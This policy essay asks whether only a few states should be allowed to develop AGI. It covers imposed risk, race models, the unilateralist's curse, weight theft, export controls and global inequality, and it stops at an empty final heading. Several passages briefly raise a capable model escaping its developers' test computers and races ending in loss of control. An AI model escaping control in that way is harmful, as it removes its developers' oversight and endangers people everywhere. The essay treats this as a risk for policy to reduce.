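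The American philosopher Robert Nozick discussed this problem in 1974 and saw no easy way to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A fixed probability threshold won't work, because a one-in-a-thousand chance is trivial if the harm is a bruise but outrageous if it is a death. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more promising test. Everyone starts with a right not to have risks imposed on them, but others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but all of them get to travel.

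Combining Hansson's test with the Commission's duty of care would allow a state to impose a risk on foreigners if it has done what it reasonably can to reduce the danger and if those foreigners gain enough from the activity to make the remaining risk fair to them. The worse the possible harm, the lower its probability has to be.

Present AGI research does badly on this test. A farmer in Malawi bears some risk from laboratories in California, imposes no comparable risk on Californians and has no assurance of a share in the gains. The states responsible also haven't done all they reasonably could to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues' panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about 21 percent, and thought that pragmatic, cost-effective measures would cut it to about 12 percent. If that is roughly right, governments were leaving a large and avoidable risk in place.

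### If the probability is in dispute

A skeptic can accept the test but deny that AGI is dangerous. At least one in 20 of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the chance of disaster at zero, and nobody can prove them wrong.

But a lack of proof that something is dangerous doesn't make it safe. Small island states faced the same objection in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when the evidence for human-caused warming was weaker. Vanuatu's ambassador said in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together oblige states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

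The precautionary principle needs a minimum standard of evidence, or anyone could block any technology by imagining a disaster. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which Druzin and colleagues cite, looked for "plausible indications of potential risks". The expert surveys seem to meet that standard comfortably. It's less clear how much the principle demands. Lawyers dispute whether it is a general rule outside environmental law, and its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, calls only for cost-effective measures. Security against theft and independent safety tests would easily qualify as cost-effective, but a worldwide ban might have enormous costs.

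### If AGI would save lives

The people harmed by a delay in AGI would include some who are poor or dying now. Nearly five million children a year die before the age of five, most of them in developing countries. If AGI led to new medicines and rapid economic growth, every year of delay would mean deaths that it could have prevented.

Some rough arithmetic shows why this objection is serious. Suppose AGI would save 10 million lives a year and a ten-year delay would make it safer. The delay would cost 100 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save more lives than it cost only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent will find such a reduction easy to believe in, while someone who thinks it is 1 percent must reject the delay. (Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.)

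The objection works only if the benefits depend on AGI and reach the people at risk. Many of those children die of diseases that vaccines, bed nets and clean water can already prevent, so a government that wants to save them has cheaper options that endanger nobody. It's also hard to justify a risk to Malawians with treatments that only Americans will be able to afford. A developing country with a credible plan to use AGI against malaria would have a better justification than a company selling office software, but it would have to show that existing models couldn't do the job.

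### If the project is far behind

A developing country's best reply is probably that its own project would add very little danger. The added danger is the probability of a catastrophe with the project minus the probability without it. Suppose India trains a model that matches the frontier of two years ago. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already download a better one, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The expert estimates cover AI development everywhere, and almost none of that risk would come from India's project.

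This seems right for now, so premise 2 is false for most projects a developing country could run. Frontier companies can't easily dismiss the reasoning, because they use a version of it when they say that a rival would build AGI if they stopped. If that excuses the leading company, it surely also excuses a laboratory two years behind.

The excuse has limits, though. Whether a model can help make a pathogen depends on its capabilities, not on how it ranks against other models. If the frontier companies reached a dangerous level of capability but kept their models under tight control, a country that reached the same level two years later with poor security would still add a great deal of risk. A small group might also discover a much better learning algorithm and catch up suddenly. And if 50 countries each claimed that their own contribution to the risk was negligible, their combined contribution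 might still be significant.

The Commission's articles sensibly make the duty a continuing one. Its example is a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake; the owner's state must then act. By the same logic, a lagging AGI project could proceed freely until it approached a dangerous level of capability, but its government would have to keep checking how close it was.

### If it is only research

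One might let every country study AGI and forbid only deployment, the release of a finished system for people to use. The Commission compares this with storing weapons. A stockpile doesn't lead to an attack unless somebody decides to use it, but the explosives may go off in storage.

A highly capable model could similarly do damage before release if it escaped from the computers where developers were testing it. Thieves could also steal its weights. The Commission's articles might not cover the resulting harm, because they apply only to harm from an activity's physical consequences, and this harm would result from someone else's decision. Morally, though, a state that guards something dangerous badly still shares the blame for what a thief does with it.

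The distinction therefore protects some kinds of research much better than others. A mathematician in Nairobi who proves theorems about learning algorithms endangers nobody directly, and small experiments are nearly as harmless. Training a frontier model is also research, but it creates the dangerous system itself.

### The same laboratory in two countries

Research on lethal pathogens raises the same problem. In 2011 a team in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets. The work might have helped the world prepare for a pandemic, but it could also have started one if the virus had leaked. People in neighbouring Belgium hadn't agreed to that risk. If the Netherlands could justify exposing them to it, that was because the laboratory had strict containment and the experiment offered knowledge that safer methods couldn't.

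If the laboratory were in Entebbe, Uganda, with the same air filters, training, backup power and outside inspectors, and the same small chance of a leak each year, Kenya's complaint against Uganda would be no stronger than Belgium's against the Netherlands. Anyone who would permit the Dutch laboratory and forbid the Ugandan one needs a reason other than the chance of an accident.

One possible reason is that a leak would do more harm in Uganda, where hospitals have fewer resources and doctors might take longer to notice an outbreak. This is a fair point, since the size of the harm matters as well as its probability. But a virus might spread faster from Rotterdam, which has one of the world's busiest ports and is an hour from a major airport. Wealth also doesn't guarantee care. The last person known to have died of smallpox caught it in 1978 in a building at the University of Birmingham that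 housed a smallpox laboratory. After a chemical disaster at the Sandoz company polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government admitted that it had failed to regulate the industry adequately.

Equal treatment also means that developing countries can't claim an exemption. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that developing and developed states generally have the same responsibilities for the companies they sponsor. Otherwise, mining companies would register wherever the rules were weakest, and AGI companies might do the same.

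The comparison with biology laboratories fails on "equal containment". Biologists have agreed safety levels for laboratories, and an inspector can test an air filter. No one has an equally reliable way to certify that a laboratory can contain AGI, whether the laboratory is in California or Entebbe.

### Who would suffer most

Uganda is much more likely to suffer from someone else's AI accident than to cause one. Abungu and colleagues argue that advanced AI would do the most harm in the Global South, which they define as more than 130 countries, excluding China. They point to weak state institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labor. They call mass deaths in these countries "particularly unjust" if the technology responsible comes from richer countries and mainly benefits them. Governments in the Global South could do little by themselves, because users can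 get around national blocks on foreign AI services and regulators lack the money and experts to police AI.

A much smaller shock, the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, hit more than 20 government agencies, led to a national emergency and cost the country about 2.4 percent of its annual output, according to Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*. They expect AI risks to fall disproportionately on states with fewer resources to absorb such shocks. A country with few electrical engineers, for instance, would need longer to restore its power grid.

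Developing countries wouldn't do worst in every disaster. Extinction would kill everyone, and a village without electricity or bank accounts has less to lose from a cyberattack than Frankfurt does. But they would probably do worst in a disaster between these extremes, such as an engineered pandemic that reached places with few hospital beds.

Saeri and colleagues' panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. The public in a democracy can at least vote out a government that neglects this responsibility, but a Ugandan has no vote in the countries where the leading companies are based.

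### The argument applies to frontier states first

Premise 2 fits the United States and China far better than it fits any other developing country or a project years behind the frontier. An American official who tells Brazil not to build AGI because it might kill people in other countries has to explain why American companies may build it when their work might do the same, and having started earlier doesn't make that work less dangerous.

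The danger to other countries therefore supports either a ban for everyone or a standard that everyone must meet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that would cover all relevant companies and governments. Under a common standard, a sufficiently capable project could continue only if outside inspectors were satisfied with its security and its control over the system, whether it was in Texas or Kampala. Poor countries might struggle to afford the safeguards, but they shouldn't proceed without them, just as a state shouldn't alter a virus it can't afford to contain.

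Neither policy would reserve AGI for a closed group of states. Anyone defending such a restriction would have to show that AGI is safer with a few developers than with many, or that the present developers are more careful than newcomers would be.

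## Whether development by a few states is safer

People who want to limit AGI development to a few states have four main arguments. Competing developers may neglect safety. If many governments can each decide to build something dangerous, one of them will probably misjudge the danger. Every additional copy of a powerful model gives thieves another target. And a small group can reach and enforce an agreement more easily than a large one.

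Restricting AGI development to a few states would not necessarily restrict it to a few developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other companies are racing one another within the United States. A treaty that barred every country except the United States and China from developing AGI would leave nearly all of today's strongest competitors free to continue.

### Racing

The argument from racing has three premises:

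1. Developers in a race give up some safety for speed.
2. The more developers there are, the more safety they give up.
3. Keeping most states out of AGI research would leave fewer developers in the race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of such a race that later work often starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

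Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, so its score, capability minus safety, is 0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 0.7 can beat it by lowering its safety to 0.2, for a score of 0.5. The weaker team then wins the race, with an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

How much risk teams will take depends on how much they mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

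In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the team gains εse/μ. But the cut also raises the chance that the team causes a disaster if it wins by ε, and it wins one time in n, so it loses ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

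With μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities usually makes this race more dangerous. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. If neither knows its own or its rival's capability, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the formulas give a risk of 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak will take fewer precautions. If each knows both, the risk is 42 percent, because a leading team that knows its rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

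Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. But Armstrong and colleagues think fewer teams are better in most situations, and recommend encouraging teams to merge.

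They make two extreme assumptions, that the slightest lead decides the race and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) relaxes both. If luck also helps decide who wins, public knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race safer, because rivals who find that they are far apart have less reason to compete. But the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's system can also do harm, which is some reason to worry about careless projects that are behind.

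In most of the more recent models, the number of competitors matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, they put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. The economists reason that a company will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (summarized in UChicago Harris 2026).

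Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates the effect with a hypothetical period in which AI is taking over AI research. Gan assumes that three companies racing through this period have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance falls to 53 percent with two companies and rises to 81 percent with four or five. A company in a larger group bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals from whom it can take the prize.

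These percentages describe a scenario and aren't forecasts, but they are useful for comparing policies. If a common rule makes all three companies slow down together, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent, a much larger drop than when one company disappears. If only one company slows to that pace and the others are free to respond, the chance is still 57 percent.

The best objection to the argument is that keeping most states out wouldn't shrink the race. The relevant n is the number of teams that might win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, some dismissive of safety. But almost all frontier training compute is now in the United States and China, so few projects elsewhere could seriously compete with OpenAI. If a treaty closed a government laboratory in India, the companies in California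 would have just as many serious rivals, whereas a merger between two of them would remove one.

A newcomer's behavior also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve matters in some circumstances, partly because private competitors become more cautious in response. A well-run Indian or Brazilian project could in theory have this effect, but it would have to be good enough for the leading companies to care about it.

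### The chance that someone misjudges

More actors can mean more danger even if they aren't competing. In 1859 an Australian landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but one person's misjudgment was enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case to illustrate the "unilateralist's curse" in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

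Suppose that switching on a certain AI system would be a disaster and that n governments could do it. All of them want what is best for the world, and each studies the question separately, but each has a probability p of wrongly concluding that the system is safe. Each government therefore refrains with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, all n refrain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

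If each government has a 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one acts is about 10 percent with 2 governments, 40 percent with 10 and 92 percent with 50.

Governments' errors wouldn't be fully independent, since officials everywhere read much the same research and listen to many of the same experts. If all governments relied on the same evidence and judged it the same way, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of disaster would be 5 percent however many governments there were. The middle column below assumes that governments are equally likely to share one judgment or to judge independently.

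| Governments able to act | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 49% | 5% |

The more likely governments are to make the same errors, the less excluding some of them improves safety. But even in the middle column, 50 governments are much more dangerous than two, so correlated errors weaken the argument for exclusion without removing it.

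A bigger problem is that a treaty allowing only the states already building AGI to continue could leave the decision with the least suitable judges. Under the curse, the most optimistic judge is the one who acts, so if building AGI now is a mistake, the states already building it are probably the ones that have underestimated the danger. The treaty would also come too late to prevent the first mistake. If an American company switches on a disastrous system, it hardly matters that Brazil might have done so too. Limiting development to a few states therefore helps only if those states would hold back.

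Bostrom and colleagues recommend other remedies. Actors can share their evidence before anyone decides. They can also demand stronger evidence when many others could act, because if everyone else has declined, the one person in favor is probably wrong. In one worked example, an actor should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54 standard deviations of the error when two actors could act, and above 1 standard deviation when four could. Actors can also leave the decision to a group or an institution. In an earlier version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though nobody would accept that rule.

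None of these remedies requires a small group. If a majority of 50 governments had to approve the AI system, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of error, a wrong decision would be almost impossible. (Requiring unanimity would cause the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic government could then block a project that was actually good.)

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't clearly favor conformity. This argument is reasonable for most inventions but less reassuring about AGI, since history can't contain a case in which one person's mistake killed everybody.

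### Theft and misuse

The argument for limiting AGI development to a few states is that more laboratories would give thieves more places to steal model weights. Even if a state built AGI carefully, a thief could steal the weights, remove the safeguards and use the model to attack a power grid.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a nonproliferation policy modeled on efforts to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Under what they call compute security, governments would track high-end AI chips much as they track fissile material, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using chips that can report their location. Information security would protect the weights of the most advanced models. AI security would give companies incentives to build in safeguards against malicious use, much as DNA synthesis companies can check orders for known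 pathogens.

Hendrycks and colleagues aim nonproliferation at terrorists and other rogue actors, and say that all nations have an interest in it. For rival superpowers they propose deterrence, in which each would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects if the rival tried to gain dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Their argument for nonproliferation therefore shows that Brazil, like the United States, should keep track of its chips and guard its model weights, but it doesn't by itself show that Brazil's government shouldn't have AGI.

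The number of laboratories also matters less than how well they guard the weights. If two laboratories each have a 20 percent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 36 percent. With six laboratories at 5 percent each, it is about 26 percent. National borders don't affect this calculation, since three laboratories in California are as many targets as one each in California, Bangalore and São Paulo.

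Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that newcomers' work would be easier to steal. A government with few security experts may be unable to protect a laboratory from a foreign intelligence service, and a project short of money may hire too few guards. This is a good reason to require strong security from anyone who trains a dangerous model, but that rule would also exclude a careless company in a rich state.

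Critics also doubt that a nuclear-style policy can work for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible facilities. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's other military secrets. AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, and its civilian and military versions look alike, so effective inspections might reveal far more than a state could tolerate. Vaynman and Volpe also believe that AI lacks the choke points that make some other technologies controllable.

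Model weights are harder to control than uranium because a thief can copy them without removing the original, and the owner may not notice. Chips do not seem to be harder to control than uranium, since one Taiwanese firm makes almost all the leading ones.

### Bargaining and monitoring

If AGI is dangerous, developers may need to agree to slow down or stop, and small groups generally reach agreement more easily. Two parties have one relationship to manage, ten have 45, and fifty have 1,225. With fewer parties, each can also watch the others more closely and is more likely to notice cheating.

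In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how two rivals might restrain themselves without a treaty. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety research or the rival catches up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on the companies' expectations.

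This result depends on whether rivals can see each other's progress. If a company can hide its progress, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Monitoring two companies is presumably easier than monitoring fifty, and this is the best argument for concentration here.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a somewhat larger group, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They argue that cartels work best when they have few members with similar interests and capabilities. The members could apply one set of rules to themselves and stricter rules to outsiders. But the cartel's purpose would be to keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, not to reserve AGI for its members. It could, for example, require special hardware or digital markers in weapons.

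Vaynman and Volpe think a pact between the United States and China would be too narrow, since other states have significant capabilities and private companies may matter as much as governments. They add that a cartel is feasible only if the first state to get AGI doesn't gain an overwhelming advantage and if cheating brings little benefit. Many people who favor restricting AGI expect the first state to gain such an advantage and cheating to bring large benefits. The more decisive they think AGI would be, the less they can rely on a small group of states to keep its promises.

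A small club also has no hold over the states it leaves out, because they have made no promises and have no obligation to admit inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has 193 parties, and its inspectors concentrate on those with relevant chemicals and factories. An AGI treaty could similarly include Rwanda at almost no cost while putting most of its inspectors in the few countries with big data centers.

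### Two hostile leaders

A world with only two AGI powers might be more dangerous than one with many modest projects. In the simplest version of the Armstrong model, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so two teams with an enmity of 1 are as dangerous as ten with an enmity of 0.2. If μ is 1, both races have a 50 percent chance of disaster, while a race between five teams with an enmity of 0.3 has a 33 percent chance. A restriction that left only the United States and China, and persuaded each that the other meant to dominate the world, could therefore raise the risk.

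*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two equal players, with the United States and China in mind. Because a catastrophe would ruin both no matter who caused it, neither becomes safer by letting the other go first. Both can therefore deploy AGI too early, even though each expects to end up worse off. Smaller disasters along the way don't stop them as long as the winner takes everything.

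This is much gloomier than Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about two companies. The difference depends on whether the race has a single decisive finish. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep earning profits and can respond to each other at any time, so each loses little by pausing if the other pauses too. If the first to reach AGI gets everything, a player that pauses may lose the whole prize. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, but governments that talk about winning an AI race probably believe it has a decisive finish.

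*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of races between states, finds that a state that is behind cuts corners to gamble for an advantage if it is highly hostile to the leader and fairly close in capability. If the rivalry is moderate or the follower is much less capable, the follower waits until it has caught up before using the risky technology. China is much closer to the dangerous case than Brazil or Kenya, yet a restrictive treaty would probably allow China to continue its research.

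Concentrating AGI development in a few states could also tempt the losing side to use force. In the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe, Karl Mueller considers preventive attacks on AI projects, such as cyberattacks, assassinations and missile strikes on data centers. He suggests that China's leaders might feel desperate if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively. If several countries were developing AGI, no single loss would seem so final, though there would also be more possible disputes.

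Similarity among the few developers would be another problem. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies are more likely to race to the bottom when their technologies are more alike. Today's frontier companies train broadly similar models on similar chips, so reducing their number to a handful wouldn't necessarily ease competition as supporters of concentration expect.

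### If a member publishes its weights

A policy of keeping dangerous models from terrorists fails if one of the permitted developers publishes those models. If a treaty let both the United States and China continue, and China kept letting its companies publish models only months behind the best closed ones, anyone with enough hardware could soon run a model close to the frontier, including people in the countries the treaty excluded. Those countries would have given up their own research without making anyone safer from misuse.

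A ban on publishing dangerous weights would close this gap, but it could make the race worse. In Gan's model, if every company published all its findings at once, no company could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. All of them would then slow down as much as under a common rule. In practice, companies are far less open than this, since they release models late and keep much of their research private. Gan also considers only accidents and loss of control, not terrorists who download an AI model.

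The arguments from racing and from theft therefore support opposite conclusions about openness. If a small group kept its weights secret, thieves would have less to steal, but its members would have more to gain from being ahead, so they would also need an agreement on the speed of development.

### Whether denial works

Even if it would be safer for fewer states to develop AGI, limiting development to them would be practical only if other states could be stopped without too much expense or harm. The largest test so far is the American effort, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips from China.

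The controls have clearly had an effect. Chinese companies are short of chips and would almost certainly have bought far more from Nvidia if they could. But the controls haven't kept China far from the frontier. Vaynman and Volpe concluded in 2025, from the success of DeepSeek's models, that even comprehensive technological containment has significant limits.

Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, which is better evidence than DeepSeek's success that a determined country can manage without American hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the first version of the US export controls. Washington closed this loophole a year later. DeepSeek's success therefore reflects weak early controls as well as clever engineering.

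It's harder to say how far the controls caused China to develop substitutes. The Chinese government had made a domestic chip industry a national goal years before 2022, but the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia, which probably sped up the effort.

Denying China chips has also made its capabilities harder to see. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times the lower end. If Chinese companies had bought those chips openly, Nvidia would know roughly how many there were. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder, so this uncertainty is a problem if Washington ever wants an agreement with Beijing.

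In the 1980s, the United States refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer, fearing military use. India set up its own development center in 1988 and had a working supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, by 1991. Export controls on nuclear technology also had a mixed record. An international suppliers' group barred India from sensitive technology until 2008, but India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

These cases don't show that every country could do the same. The PARAM 8000 used processors from a British company, and no alternative supplier could sell a country today's best AI chips in bulk. Rwanda couldn't respond to an embargo by building a company like Huawei. Denial seems to work best against countries with little industry of their own, which are also the least likely to build AGI. It delays a large, determined state, and the value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses the time to make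 AI safer.

### How careful the leaders are

Restricting AGI development to the present leaders would be easier to defend if they were unusually careful, but independent assessments give little support for this. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades from a panel of outside experts. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba got grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute has strong views and the grades are now a year old, but other observers have reached similar conclusions.

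*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) describes the competing companies' approach to catastrophic risk as "we'll deal with it when we get there". Miles Brundage, who wrote another chapter of the volume on the AGI race, thinks that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected market pressure to push companies to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was probable.

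In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general). As Gan describes it, each company should have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. These measures could reduce the danger, but the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. It also doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI. In Gan's model, companies that must devote more computing power to safety respond partly by racing faster. Raising the share devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk from 75 to about 54 percent, a much smaller reduction than a common speed limit would achieve.

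Newcomers might well develop AGI less safely than the leading companies, which at least employ safety researchers and have experience testing powerful models. A ministry in a hurry to catch up might have neither. A new project could copy published safety methods, but it would still need people who understood them. But the poor grades of some established companies suggest that experience at the frontier doesn't guarantee care. If carefulness is the reason for letting someone build AGI, a government should test for it directly, and some current developers might fail.

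### Few developers or few states

Racing is a reason to have fewer developers, and a stronger reason to hold those that remain to a common limit on the pace of development. At present, it isn't a reason to exclude states that are far behind. If the United States merged its leading AI companies into a single project and China did the same, the number of serious competitors would fall to about two, without any new restriction on Brazil or India. Barring Brazil and India while leaving American and Chinese companies alone would not change the number of serious competitors.

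Having fewer developers also helps prevent theft if it means there are fewer copies of dangerous model weights and they are better guarded. Those copies could be in any country that can protect them. A laboratory jointly owned by a hundred states would still give thieves only one target.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to remove the power of any developer or state to go ahead alone, most importantly the states that have already done so. It is not in itself a reason to limit development to a few developers or a few states.

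The only argument that favors development by a few states is that they could reach agreement more easily. The United States and China could probably agree on a pause sooner than 190 governments could, and that speed might be decisive in an emergency. But this is a reason for a few states to negotiate limits and accept them first, not for them to keep building AGI while forbidding it to others.

The case for excluding states would be stronger if AGI became cheap enough for dozens of governments to build. Each new project could then be a serious competitor, a place to steal weights from and another party to any agreement. But a project that cheap would also need few chips, so an embargo would be much less likely to stop it.

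## Whether restriction would entrench inequality

Suppose a few states kept AGI to themselves and never had an accident. Other countries could still object that the owners would leave them behind for good. To make good that objection, they have to establish four things:

1. AGI would bring large gains to whoever controls it.
2. Countries without permission to build AGI couldn't get comparable gains in other ways.
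3. The resulting gap would last.
4. It would be unjust for some states to impose that gap on others.

Governments that want to restrict AGI can hardly deny premise 1, because a technology that brought only small gains wouldn't be worth restricting. Premises 2 and 3 are more doubtful, and it matters a lot whether the gap is in income or in power.

### Income and power

Countries can be unequal in income, meaning what their people can afford, or in power, meaning what their governments can make each other do. Kuwait was far richer per person than Iraq in 1990, but the Iraqi army overran it in two days. North Korea is very poor, but its nuclear weapons make other governments reluctant to attack it.

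AGI could narrow the income gap between countries while widening the power gap, though nearly all the evidence so far is about income. A Ghanaian family might get an excellent AI doctor for a few cents a visit, while the state that owned the AI had better weapons, spies and trade negotiators than Ghana could ever have.

### Who uses AI now

By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). In low-income countries the share was only 0.7 percent. The two middle-income groups weren't far above that, at 4.7 percent for the lower group and 5.8 percent for the upper. The gap is even wider across the whole population, because fewer people in low-income countries are online. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) puts internet use at 93 percent of people in high-income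 countries and 27 percent in low-income ones, so almost one person in four uses ChatGPT in high-income countries and about one in 500 in low-income countries.

ChatGPT use is a poor measure of AI adoption in countries like China, where most people use other systems. Microsoft instead estimates how many people use any generative AI tool, adjusting data from its own products for things like internet access and market share. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that by this estimate, 27.5 percent of working-age people in developed countries and 15.4 percent in developing ones used AI in early 2026. The gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since late 2025.

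The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is smaller among businesses. About a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. But the World Bank surveyed only formal firms with at least five workers, and more than half of workers in the poorer countries are self-employed.

Nobody forbade the non-users to use AI. Microsoft's researchers blame poor internet access, a lack of basic digital skills and a lack of electricity.

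### Growth in rich and poor countries

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on productivity by multiplying how much it speeds up a task by the share of such tasks in the economy. The World Bank applied this method to 52 countries and found that the expected gains in advanced economies were more than double those in developing ones. About two-thirds of the difference arises because advanced economies use AI more widely.

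In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, so they would keep catching up, but much more slowly. Without AI, they would double in size relative to advanced economies in about 25 years. With it, they would need about 56. (In the least optimistic scenario, AI adds just 0.1 points to growth in advanced economies and hardly changes anything.)

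These estimates assume today's jobs and rates of use, so they provide little information about AGI. But they do show that a country can fall behind even if nothing restricts what it builds.

AGI might widen the gap between rich and poor countries by making labor less valuable. Poor countries have plenty of workers and little capital, so they would lose the most if income moved from wages to the owners of machines. The European Union shows early signs of this shift. A doubling of a region's AI innovation there is associated with a fall of 0.6 to 1.6 percent in labor's share of income. The effect is small, but AGI could replace far more workers than today's AI does.

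### Call centers and software work

Many countries have grown by selling cheap labor to richer ones, first in factories and more recently in call centers and software. United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* argues that AI is destroying this route, perhaps irreversibly, by moving the advantage in trade from labor to data, computing and algorithms.

So far, AI's damage to jobs has been mostly limited to high-income countries. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. Data on online job advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025 show that demand for work AI can easily do fell markedly in high-income countries. The fall elsewhere was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

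Service exporters have more reason to worry. In South Asia, listings for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace fell by about 20 percent, and hiring slowed most at the local branches of multinational companies. One large freelance platform reported that work outsourced to developing countries fell 39 percent in 2025. Other studies find that AI has no effect on outsourcing, or even increases it by making workers abroad more productive.

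These jobs are few but important to growth. In Kenya, finance, professional services and information technology provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

An AGI built in India could replace call center workers in Bangalore just as easily as an American one. But its profits would go to Indian owners, and the Indian government could tax those profits to support the people who lost their jobs. Taxing a company in California would be much harder. This is the best economic reason for a country to want its own AGI, though it depends on the government actually sharing the money.

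### The invisibility hypothesis

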